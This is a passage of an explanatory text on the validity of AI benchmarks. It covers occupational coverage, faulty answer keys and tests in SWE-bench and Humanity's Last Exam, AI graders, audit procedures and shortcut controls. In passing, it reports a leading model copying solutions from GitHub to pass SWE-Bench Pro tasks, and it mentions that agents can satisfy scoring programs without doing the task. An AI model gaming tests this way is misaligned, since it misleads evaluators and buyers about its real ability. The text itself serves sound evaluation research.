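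Scores for small groups are much less certain than the total. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 questions on professional knowledge in 116 occupations, divided among major occupational groups in proportion to their wage bills (employment multiplied by average pay). GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% overall but 0% for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that employers look at such differences, but there are only about four questions per occupation. If GPT-5.4 had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, we would expect it to miss all four in about 2.6% of occupations, or three out of 116. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that it knows nothing about an occupation. The gap between broad groups is based on more questions. The leading models scored about 78–80% on healthcare practitioners and 36–43% on office and administrative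 support.

### Evidence-centred benchmark design

A tester makes many such choices, and later readers can judge them only if someone has written them down. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted a procedure from educational testing for this. The benchmark maker first states the intended use: which systems will take the test, who will read the results and how those readers should interpret and use them. Five sets of decisions follow, which Liu and colleagues call modules:

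1. Capability: define the abilities to measure and explain why the intended use calls for them.
2. Content: build a pool of items and explain how each one draws out evidence of an ability.
3. Adaptation: fix the instructions and worked examples each system receives, so that the format doesn't put some systems at a disadvantage.
4. Assembly: choose items from the pool, with enough for every ability.
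5. Evidence: turn responses into marks and marks into a score.

In each module, the maker describes the choice, justifies it and supports the justification with theory or data. The last step takes the most work. For the content module, it could involve having experts check whether the items capture the ability. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier such check on benchmarks meant to detect stereotyping. One item contained the statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. This is true, so a model that prefers the statement has not shown a harmful stereotype.

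The contract firm could use the same modules. The firm would use the test to decide whether to stop paying the lawyer, so the capability module has to include handling amendments, and the assembly module has to specify how many amended contracts the test needs.

Liu and colleagues used a 20-question worksheet to try the procedure on three existing benchmarks. SuperGLUE's makers included a test of causal reasoning without explaining how it contributes to general language understanding. HELM, the benchmark from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, uses at most 1,000 items per dataset, and its makers don't describe how they selected them. They also reused BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users, to measure social bias without showing that it was suitable for that. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so some of the missing reasons may exist elsewhere,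 but a buyer who reads the same papers wouldn't find them either.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* is a useful example because it documents how its items were chosen to represent work in the economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o to label every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighted by their relevance, importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

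The procedure assigns each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, with some odd results. OpenAI's announcement of the test, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), lists private detectives under retail trade and concierges under real estate.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work and matched them to O*NET tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task received an average of five human reviews. One reviewer had to come from the occupation and judge whether the task represented that occupation and whether a colleague could complete it with the materials provided.

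Experts gave the full set an average of 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness. The public tasks cover only 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks (14%) and 26 of the 41 general work activities. Both results can be true because each task may be typical of its occupation even if the collection leaves out most of the work people in that occupation do.

According to Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval's main omissions are manual work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Child and family social workers are among the 44 occupations, but a test without conversations can cover only the written side of their job. The prompts also contain all the context. In practice, OpenAI notes, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right approach. To see how much this mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the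 prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations but assigned 30 tasks to each, so an average over all the tasks gives concierges as much weight as general and operations managers. The results for the relevant occupation are more useful to an employer, although with five public tasks in each occupation, they are very imprecise.

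The 2025 abstract of *GDPval* referred to "economically valuable tasks". The abstract of the conference version (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this to "economically valuable knowledge-work tasks", which fits the test's items better.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general-purpose benchmark from shares of GDP or an occupational list. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, so their test covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. *JobBench* (2026) instead uses the workflows that experts most want to delegate. Each rule suits a different purpose. An investor tracking the most advanced models might prefer GDPx, but a housing agency would learn little from it about its own work.

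### How much of the work agent tests cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the labour market as a whole. Agents are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, for example in a web browser. GPT-5 matched examples from each benchmark to two lists derived from O*NET, one of job families and one of work activities. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 work activities (85.4%).

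This count is generous, because one matching example is enough to cover a category. Wang and colleagues estimate that legal work is 70% digital, but it accounts for only 0.3% of the examples, or about 58 of 19,179. They estimate that management is 88% digital, and it accounts for 1.4%. Most of the examples come from computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and check.

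Coverage figures also depend heavily on who does the matching. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found only 24 covered, whereas Wang and colleagues found 35 covered with a tenth as many benchmarks. One likely reason is that the 2026 paper assigned whole benchmarks, while Wang and colleagues matched individual examples. Sun and colleagues used their own list of 55 fields of mostly digital work and found that 16 major benchmarks together left out 13 of them. A buyer can't treat any of these figures as the share of a job that a system has been tested on, but the gaps in management and legal work are large enough that they would remain even if researchers disagreed considerably about the matching.

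Test items can cover very little of the work in a single occupation. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the score for economists is 0.88, based on 114 items that cover two of the ten relevant work activities. The score measures performance on only those two activities, although the label "economist" suggests a much wider range.

### Exams written for people

Professional exams seem to avoid these problems because experts have already chosen the questions and society already trusts the results. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks draw on human exams or other existing sources.

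The bar exam, used to license American lawyers, tests knowledge of the law and the ability to apply it in writing. A law firm that hires someone who has passed also assumes that the new lawyer will remember what a client said last week, notice that a page is missing from a file and ask before guessing. The exam doesn't need to test these abilities because almost any adult who can learn that much law has them, so a pass is evidence of the untested abilities too. Most states also require a law degree and a review of the candidate's character, so the exam isn't the only evidence that someone is fit to practice.

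A language model learns from text and training exercises, so it may know the law without having the skills that usually accompany that knowledge in a person. Freiesleben's examples of models that reason very well but have poor working memory suggest that a model can have one ability without another that people usually have alongside it. If a model passes a law exam without having seen the answers, the result is still evidence that it has the legal skills tested. It is much weaker evidence of the other abilities that employers infer when a person passes.

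Another reason exam designers leave out what people find easy is that a question every candidate answers correctly doesn't help separate strong candidates from weak ones. A test for AI needs some of those questions. Bean and colleagues also point out that human exams seldom repeat a question in different words, although small changes in wording can affect a model's answer.

Some researchers use exam results to measure abilities well beyond what the exam tests. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of which jobs AI might displace, scores AI at 0.93 for the general ability "written expression", citing GPT-4's results on the bar exam and an exam for financial analysts as the source. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* lists the bar exam as one of only two benchmarks for "Developing Objectives and Strategies", although bar candidates answer set questions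 and don't choose objectives for an organisation.

A law firm could still use the bar exam as one part of a test. It would list the parts of a junior lawyer's work, mark those the exam covers, and write new items for the abilities the firm assumes a human recruit has. One item might be a client file with a page missing, where the right response is to ask for the page.

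## Checking the reference answers and the scoring rule

If a law firm tests a system on a client file with a page missing, someone has to decide beforehand that asking for the page is right and guessing is wrong. Every test item depends on a similar decision about what counts as correct. A score measures how often a system's responses agree with the reference answers under a particular scoring rule, so faults in the reference answers or the rule limit what anyone can conclude from the score.

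In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) consider a programming task valid only if its tests accept every solution that follows the instruction and reject all others. The same standard works for an answer key.

### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example from a test on notice periods | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The contract requires 90 days and the key has 60. | Too low |
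| Several right answers | The key lists "90 days" but not the equally correct "by 2 October". | Too low |
| Underspecified question | Nothing indicates whether to count working days or calendar days. | Too low |
| Check too strict | The rule rejects "90 days (clause 14)". | Too low |
| Check that misses errors | The rule accepts any response containing "90", including one that lists every number in the contract. | Too high |

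A wrong answer key can be hard to spot. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, had an item on speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to give the expected share of the draft that the second model would accept if the two models were identical. The key's answer was below 1, on the grounds that different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) corrected it to exactly 1, as the theory predicts. An engineer might still defend the old answer for real hardware, so the question was arguably underspecified as well.

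The same fault can look like a vague question or an overly strict check. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task about a date form that crashes when a user enters a huge year. Under the bug report, a fix only has to stop the crash. The test also requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0", so a fix that stops the crash but returns the user's own input fails. A tester could add the requirement to the report or loosen the test, and these repairs produce different tasks.

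Checks that miss errors are easy to overlook because nobody complains when a wrong answer passes. One task in APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark, asks for a script that uploads a list of users to online storage. Hua and colleagues wrote three wrong scripts for it. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled the email addresses. All three passed all six tests, which checked that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrived in the right place. One more check, comparing the uploaded rows with the original list, caught all three. Hua and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a script could alter the source data and still pass.

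### The effect on the score

Suppose that a system would answer a share a of the items correctly if all the keys were sound. A share e of the keys is faulty, and on those items the system's response matches the key with probability c. The system scores a on the sound items, which make up 1 − e of the test, and c on the rest. The observed score is

S = a(1 − e) + ec

With a true accuracy of 95%, 10% faulty keys and a 5% chance of matching a faulty key, the score is

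0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

The system appears to get 14% of the items wrong when it actually gets 5% wrong. If no response can match a faulty key, c is 0 and even a perfect system scores only 1 − e. If the faulty items accept any response, c is 1 and the system with the 5% error rate scores 95.5%. A test with both kinds of fault can therefore produce a total that looks about right while marking many individual responses wrongly.

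Suppose a fraction e of the items have faulty keys, and a system gives the key's wrong answer on a fraction c of those items. If two systems have the same c, the faulty keys multiply the gap between their scores by 1 − e but don't change their order. If c differs, the order can reverse. With 10% faulty keys, a system with a true accuracy of 90% and a c of 10% scores 82%, while one with a true accuracy of 88% and a c of 50% scores 84.2%. This could happen if the second system had learned from sources that contain the same mistakes as the key.

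The contract firm wants at most 0.5% of its calendar entries to be wrong. If it checks them against an answer key that is wrong for 2% of contracts, a flawless system will appear to fail on up to 2% of contracts. To confirm that a system meets the 0.5% limit, the firm needs an answer key with an error rate well below 0.5%.

### OpenAI's two audits of programming tests

Each task in SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem with it, usually a bug report. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, which is graded with software tests the model never sees. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

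OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. For example, one task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show type information. Its tests require a new function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. In one such task, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three although the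 description covered only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could solve more than 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slow progress could have been largely due to flaws in the test. But 83.6% isn't a strict limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, probably with the help of memorised details.

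The 59.4% figure applies to the tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model had failed, and not to the whole benchmark. This selection finds tests that are too strict but tends to miss tests that are too weak, which would be more common among the tasks that models pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, then reported a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which classed 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken.

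| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks found | About 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of the whole test | At least 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The faults were tests that were too strict or checked too little of the requested change, and instructions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Since nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, the true share could be higher.

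OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new tests instead of adapting old bug reports. That would give developers more control over the instructions, but the instructions could still be incomplete. The prompts in the *DeepSWE* benchmark were written from scratch and reviewed, but *TestJack* (2026) still classes 29 of the benchmark's 113 tasks as underspecified.

### How a system can pass a broken task

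A score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro means passing about 587 of 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, 219 are broken and 512 are sound. A system with that score must then have passed at least 75 of the broken tasks, or 34%, even if it solved every sound one. The minimum is 28% if 200 tasks are broken and 42% if 249 are. Under the 30% estimate, a system that solved a more realistic 90% of the sound tasks would have passed about 58% of the broken ones.

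Weak tests explain some of these passes, because an incomplete patch can pass them. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By their count of broken tasks, at least 105 passes need explaining, so weak tests probably don't account for all of them.

A model can also guess what a strict test requires. The surrounding code may suggest a name or an error message, and models often make the same choices as the original developers. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks in which the tests accepted only one of several reasonable choices, yet nearly all the leading systems passed.

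The model may have remembered the developers' fix, or found it online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed, and that it still passed only 237 of them once they blocked access. Finally, some tasks flagged as broken may be sound. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 tasks that their AI-assisted audits had flagged, the engineers left 45 unchanged because they judged that the reported fault was not real.

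The difference between these explanations matters to a buyer because following a project's conventions without being told is a useful skill in a programmer, while copying the answer is no evidence of skill at writing it. The total of 80.3% includes both.

### What happens after a repair

To estimate how much credit strict tests withhold, Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges compare the instructions with the tests for every task. The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro as too strict. On Verified, the 30 leading systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Put into the score formula, those figures give

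0.766 × 88% + 0.234 × 31% = 74.7%

The systems might not score 88% on a sound test, because the flagged tasks may also be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. They treat their estimated gain, a median of 45 tasks or 9 percentage points per system, as an upper limit.

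Other researchers have repaired the opposite fault. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to Verified and rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted. For a system scoring 75%, that would be a loss of 15 points, more than the most it could expect to gain from looser tests. Some of the added tests might be too strict in turn, so the net effect is uncertain, but correcting only the failures would clearly bias the score upwards. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch that passes is a further question.)

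Dan and colleagues took another approach to SWE-Bench Pro, leaving almost all the hidden tests unchanged and rewriting instructions that omitted a requirement. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. The team repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, together 66% of the benchmark. That is about twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but 223 of the repairs changed only the files that run the grading. Many of these repairs prevented crashes or removed irrelevant tests, and not all of the faults they fixed would have changed a score.

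On the remaining 642 tasks, the best system scored 99.4%. The rise from 80.3% reflects newer models as well as repairs, so before-and-after results on the same tasks are better evidence of the repairs' effect. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, no earlier configuration had solved 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The repairs make the grading fairer, but they also make the instructions more complete than most bug reports, so the systems will probably perform worse at a company whose developers receive two-line complaints.

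### Errors in question-and-answer tests

Answer keys for written questions have similar problems. An early example was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Gema and colleagues rechecked part of it and released the result as MMLU-Redux. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, and errors in the key matter more at scores that high. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and a system scores 92% without ever matching those wrong answers, five of its eight apparent errors per hundred questions come from the key.

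Hard tests are also vulnerable to wrong answer keys, because selecting questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong keys. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and kept only those that leading models failed. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If 3% of those attempts, about 2,100, had a wrong key and the models never matched one, wrong keys would make up 16% of the 13,000.

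The human review of Humanity's Last Exam could not remove all the errors. Phan and colleagues told reviewers they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse reported in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set.

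In further checks of their own, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. They prefer to use several reviewers and a reply from the question's author, because in some cases one person knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Such cases are a good reason to hear from the author, but they also show that most of the reviewers can be wrong, so the disagreement rate is only a rough guide to the share of reference answers that are wrong.

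Zhai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which does not affect scores.

Their results for GPT-5.2 show how the formula works in practice. On questions with a revised question or answer, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. On the full set of text questions, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. The two increases imply that about 26% of the questions had a revision that could affect the score, and that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the rest:

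- Before: 0.74 × 40% + 0.26 × 14.4% = 33.3%
- After: 0.74 × 40% + 0.26 × 52.5% = 43.3%

If the revised questions were as hard as the others, the formula would have predicted about 40% on them too. The result may have been higher because the revisions made the questions clearer and therefore easier, or because the unrevised group still contained faulty questions. The use of models in the review may also have contributed. Reviewers who look for keys that differ from every model's answer are likely to miss wrong keys that match the models' answer, so their corrections will tend to raise scores.

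### When experts disagree

Some items have no single right answer, even after careful review. Suppose three lawyers read an ambiguous clause in one of the firm's contracts, and two conclude that it requires 60 days' notice and the third 90. An answer key based on the majority view would mark 60 as correct and 90 as wrong, although 90 is safer for a firm that loses more by missing a deadline than by deciding early.

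The scoring rule can allow for this by accepting any answer that a qualified reader can defend, or by giving credit for sending the contract to a lawyer. The right choice depends on what the firm will do with the response. The tester should also have another expert answer the same items. If an experienced lawyer agrees with the key on only 85% of them, a system's score of 85% does not show that it makes more mistakes than the lawyer.

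Deleting disputed items makes a test easier to score, but it also changes what the test represents. Phan and colleagues excluded open-ended and subjective questions from the start. Zhai and colleagues then limited their repairs to five fields in which experts can check the answers reliably, including mathematics and chemistry. Among the questions that failed their first check, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the judgements in engineering, the humanities and social science were "uncertain". A test made up only of settled items would therefore lean towards mathematics and the sciences, and within each field towards the questions that are easiest to settle.

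The same could happen to the firm. If its lawyers agree on 160 of 200 contracts and the product gets 152 of these right, it scores 95% on them. If it gets only 20 of the 40 disputed contracts right once a senior lawyer has ruled on them, its accuracy on all 200 is 86%. The firm needs both figures because disputed contracts will keep arriving. Zhai and colleagues set a good example by publishing the 689 uncertain questions with the source of each doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it.

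### Rubrics

Testers often grade a report or spreadsheet with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric makes grading more consistent, but graders who follow it closely will also miss whatever it omits. The public rubric for the GDPval grant-management task has 54 points. Hua and colleagues found that it covers presentation and citations but omits two of the prompt's requirements: the tool has to work for all types of applicant, and it has to treat conflicts of interest differently from other topics. A response could ignore both requirements and still earn full marks.

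A tester can match each requirement in the prompt to a criterion in the rubric and add any missing criteria. It is better to make essential requirements conditions for passing than to award points for them, because otherwise points for good formatting can offset a dangerous mistake. The tester should also check that the score comes from the rubric. In the APEX-SWE task on uploading users, the rubric mentions reading the right file, but the software tests alone determine the pass or fail mark.

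### AI graders

Large tests often use a language model to apply the key or the rubric. In Humanity's Last Exam, the grader receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and is instructed to decide whether the two answers match without trying to solve the problem. This keeps the grader from substituting its own answer, but if the reference answer is wrong, the grader will still mark responses against it. Applying a rubric takes more judgement, which leaves more room for grader mistakes.

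If a grader passes a share t of the good responses and a share f of the bad ones, a system that gives good responses with probability a will have an observed score of

S = at + (1 − a)f, so a = (S − f) / (t − f)

If a grader passes 95% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, an observed score of 80% corresponds to a true rate of about 82%. Correcting the score this way requires trustworthy estimates of both pass rates, which may differ from one system to another. For instance, a grader that is lenient towards long responses would pass a larger share of the bad responses from a system that writes at length.

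Aggarwal and Hu's validation of their two AI judges is a good example to follow, although the judges assessed tests instead of responses. They assembled 344 tasks that were clearly too strict or clearly fine according to earlier evidence. They used 138 to develop the judges' instructions and kept 206 for a single final trial. Before that trial, they set targets of catching at least 70% of the too-strict tasks and wrongly flagging at most 15% of the fine ones. They counted a task as flagged only when both judges flagged it, and this caught 89% and wrongly flagged 4%. One of the judges alone would have wrongly flagged 18%.

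These error rates come from clear cases, and borderline ones are harder. The two judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 in the final trial but about 0.6 on the full benchmarks. The judges also caught 97% of the strict tasks from SWE-bench but 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, so a grader that works on one kind of material needs to be checked again before it is used on another. A tester should also read the grader's reasons. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which counting every flag on a faulty task as a success, whatever the reason given, overstated the share of faults found by up to 54 percentage points.

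### An audit procedure

A tester can combine these methods into an audit of an existing test:

1. **Draw a random sample.** This gives an estimate for the whole test. If 8 of 100 items are faulty, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. Items that every strong system fails deserve a separate review, but they should not count towards the estimate.
2. **Have experts answer before they see the key.** They should write out their reasoning. The makers of a mathematics benchmark described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) found that writing down solutions exposed mistakes in several of their own questions.
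3. **Resolve differences with the author.** At least two experts should consider each disputed item and hear the author's reply. If they still disagree, the tester records the item as disputed.
4. **Try known responses on the scoring rule.** The reference answer should pass and an empty response should fail. Correct responses in another form should pass, and plausible wrong ones should fail. For tasks that run software, the auditors in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) also require a known correct solution to pass reliably within the time and computing limits.
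5. **Read passes as well as failures.** Strong systems are useful here, because they produce solutions the author did not expect. Dan and colleagues found 39 suspect tasks by examining failed runs that a comparison of instructions and tests had missed.
6. **Repair the item or drop it.** Somebody who has not seen the old version should then solve the new one. The tester also needs to check whether the dropped items have changed the mix of work.
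7. **Calculate the score again, with limits.** Suppose that a system passed 400 of 500 items, including 25 of 40 that remain disputed. It scores 81.5% on the undisputed items. Over all 500, it scores 75% if every disputed response is wrong and 83% if every one is right.
8. **Publish the verdict on each item and a new version number.** Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not the labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate a score without the faulty ones. Ganhotra asks for a second score on the cleaner part of a test whenever one exists.

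## Testing whether the system used a shortcut

Even if every reference answer is sound, a system may reach it by a shortcut. For instance, the contract vendor's system might copy whichever number comes before the word "days". To check this, a tester could start each clause with an added sentence requiring payment within 30 days. If the system still finds the notice period, it isn't copying the first such number. It could still be picking the largest number in the clause, and the tester would need a different change to check for that.

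A change of this kind is called a control. Each control rules out one explanation of the system's success and leaves all the others open, so the tester has to name the suspected shortcut before choosing a control. A score that falls is harder to interpret than one that holds up, because the change may also have made the items more difficult, less clear or unfamiliar in format. (Agents can also satisfy a scoring program without doing the task, as *EvalSafetyGap* describes.)

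### The Winograd schemas

The best-known attempt to design a test without shortcuts is *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern. They wanted an alternative to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. One of their items reads: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The system has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. In the item's twin, "small" replaces "big", and the right answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

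The test includes one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the switched word, such as "choose the noun that comes first", gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it is right on one and wrong on the other, and scores 50% on average. Levesque and colleagues argued that a system could do better only by working out what was going on in the sentence. In this case, it would need to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

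Switching a word doesn't prevent a shortcut that relies on that word. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it was going so fast", a system can choose the racecar just because racecars and speed often appear together in text. Levesque and colleagues changed the racecar to a delivery truck for this reason, and required every schema to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would give the answer. Their strongest claim was that anything that passed would very probably be thinking as people do, but they preferred to defend the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

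The Winograd Schema Challenge seemed far beyond the technology of the time. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six entries in a 2016 competition scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. By November 2019, a language model had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences.

### How WinoGrande's makers filtered out word associations

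The team that reached 90.1% doubted that the score measured what it appeared to measure. An earlier study had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association, despite the care taken in writing them. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) argue that people who write test items unknowingly repeat their own habits, and that a model can learn those habits.

They paid online workers to write 77,000 new problems in pairs. Three other workers checked each problem. It survived if most of them answered correctly, and if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible and that the words near the pronoun didn't give the answer away. This left 53,000 problems. Sakaguchi and colleagues then ran a filter called AFLITE to find cues that people miss:

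1. Train RoBERTa, a language model, on 6,000 of the problems, and use it to convert each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers to predict the right option from the embedding, each on a different random sample of 10,000 problems. Try each classifier on the problems outside its sample.
3. For each problem, calculate the share of these predictions that are right.
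4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest shares, as long as those shares are at least 75%.
5. Repeat until a round removes fewer than 500 problems or fewer than 10,000 are left.

The filter kept 12,282 problems. It removed a pair in which William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one problem and very strong in the other. A system can solve both by matching "weak" to the person described negatively and "strong" to the person described positively. The filter kept a pair in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one problem and more in the other. People scored 94% on WinoGrande. The best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many WinoGrande problems they had trained on.

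AFLITE can remove cues that nobody has thought of, but it can't distinguish a cue from relevant knowledge that RoBERTa happened to represent well. Like the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam, it can also increase the share of faulty items. Kocijan and colleagues found that some of the remaining sentences were hard to understand and others were easy to solve by association. In one of the easy ones, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the system has to say who had "terrible nerves".

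The filter also weakened the original safeguard, because it often removed only one twin from a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the problems had no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. On those problems, a rule that ignores the switched word is not guaranteed to score 50%.

A later model, UNICORN, scored about 91% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, concluded that neither result showed common sense. They had assumed that because people use commonsense knowledge to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. Their view of what language models could do dates from 2022, and models have improved enormously since. The mistake they describe is in the inference from the score, though, and a better model doesn't repair it. (Gevers and Daelemans later found that such tests predict performance on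 only some related tasks, as they report in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026).)

### Withholding part of the question

If a system can answer without information that the question is supposed to require, the rest of the item must contain a usable cue. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested for such cues by removing parts of Winograd schemas, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." One version deleted both nouns, and another kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

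A RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 60.7% without the nouns and 64.9% on the partial sentences, where guessing would give 50%. If a system has a reliable cue for a share s of the items and guesses among k options on the rest, its accuracy is

a = s + (1 − s)/k, so s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing between two options is right half the time, so a score of 64.9% corresponds to cues for about 30% of the schemas. On WinoGrande the model scored 53.1% in both versions, which corresponds to cues for about 6% of the schemas. The filter had therefore removed most of the cues that this control can detect.

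The same control has had its largest recent effect on tests of medical images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks, but left out the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. The three medical or biological benchmarks were the most affected.

Those percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On a test of yes/no questions, a system that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. The results for MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, look different once chance is taken out:

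| Model | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Kept above the 20% chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores and counts that Asadi and colleagues report. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the three models, did best with the images and worst without them, so the effect varies among strong models, though it is large in all three.

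A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this, and *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, offers evidence that images do help. It compares each model's answers to the same questions with and without the images. For several open models, adding the images changed about 20% of answers from wrong to right and 7–10% from right to wrong. Reporting only the net gain of 10 to 13 points would hide how many answers changed.

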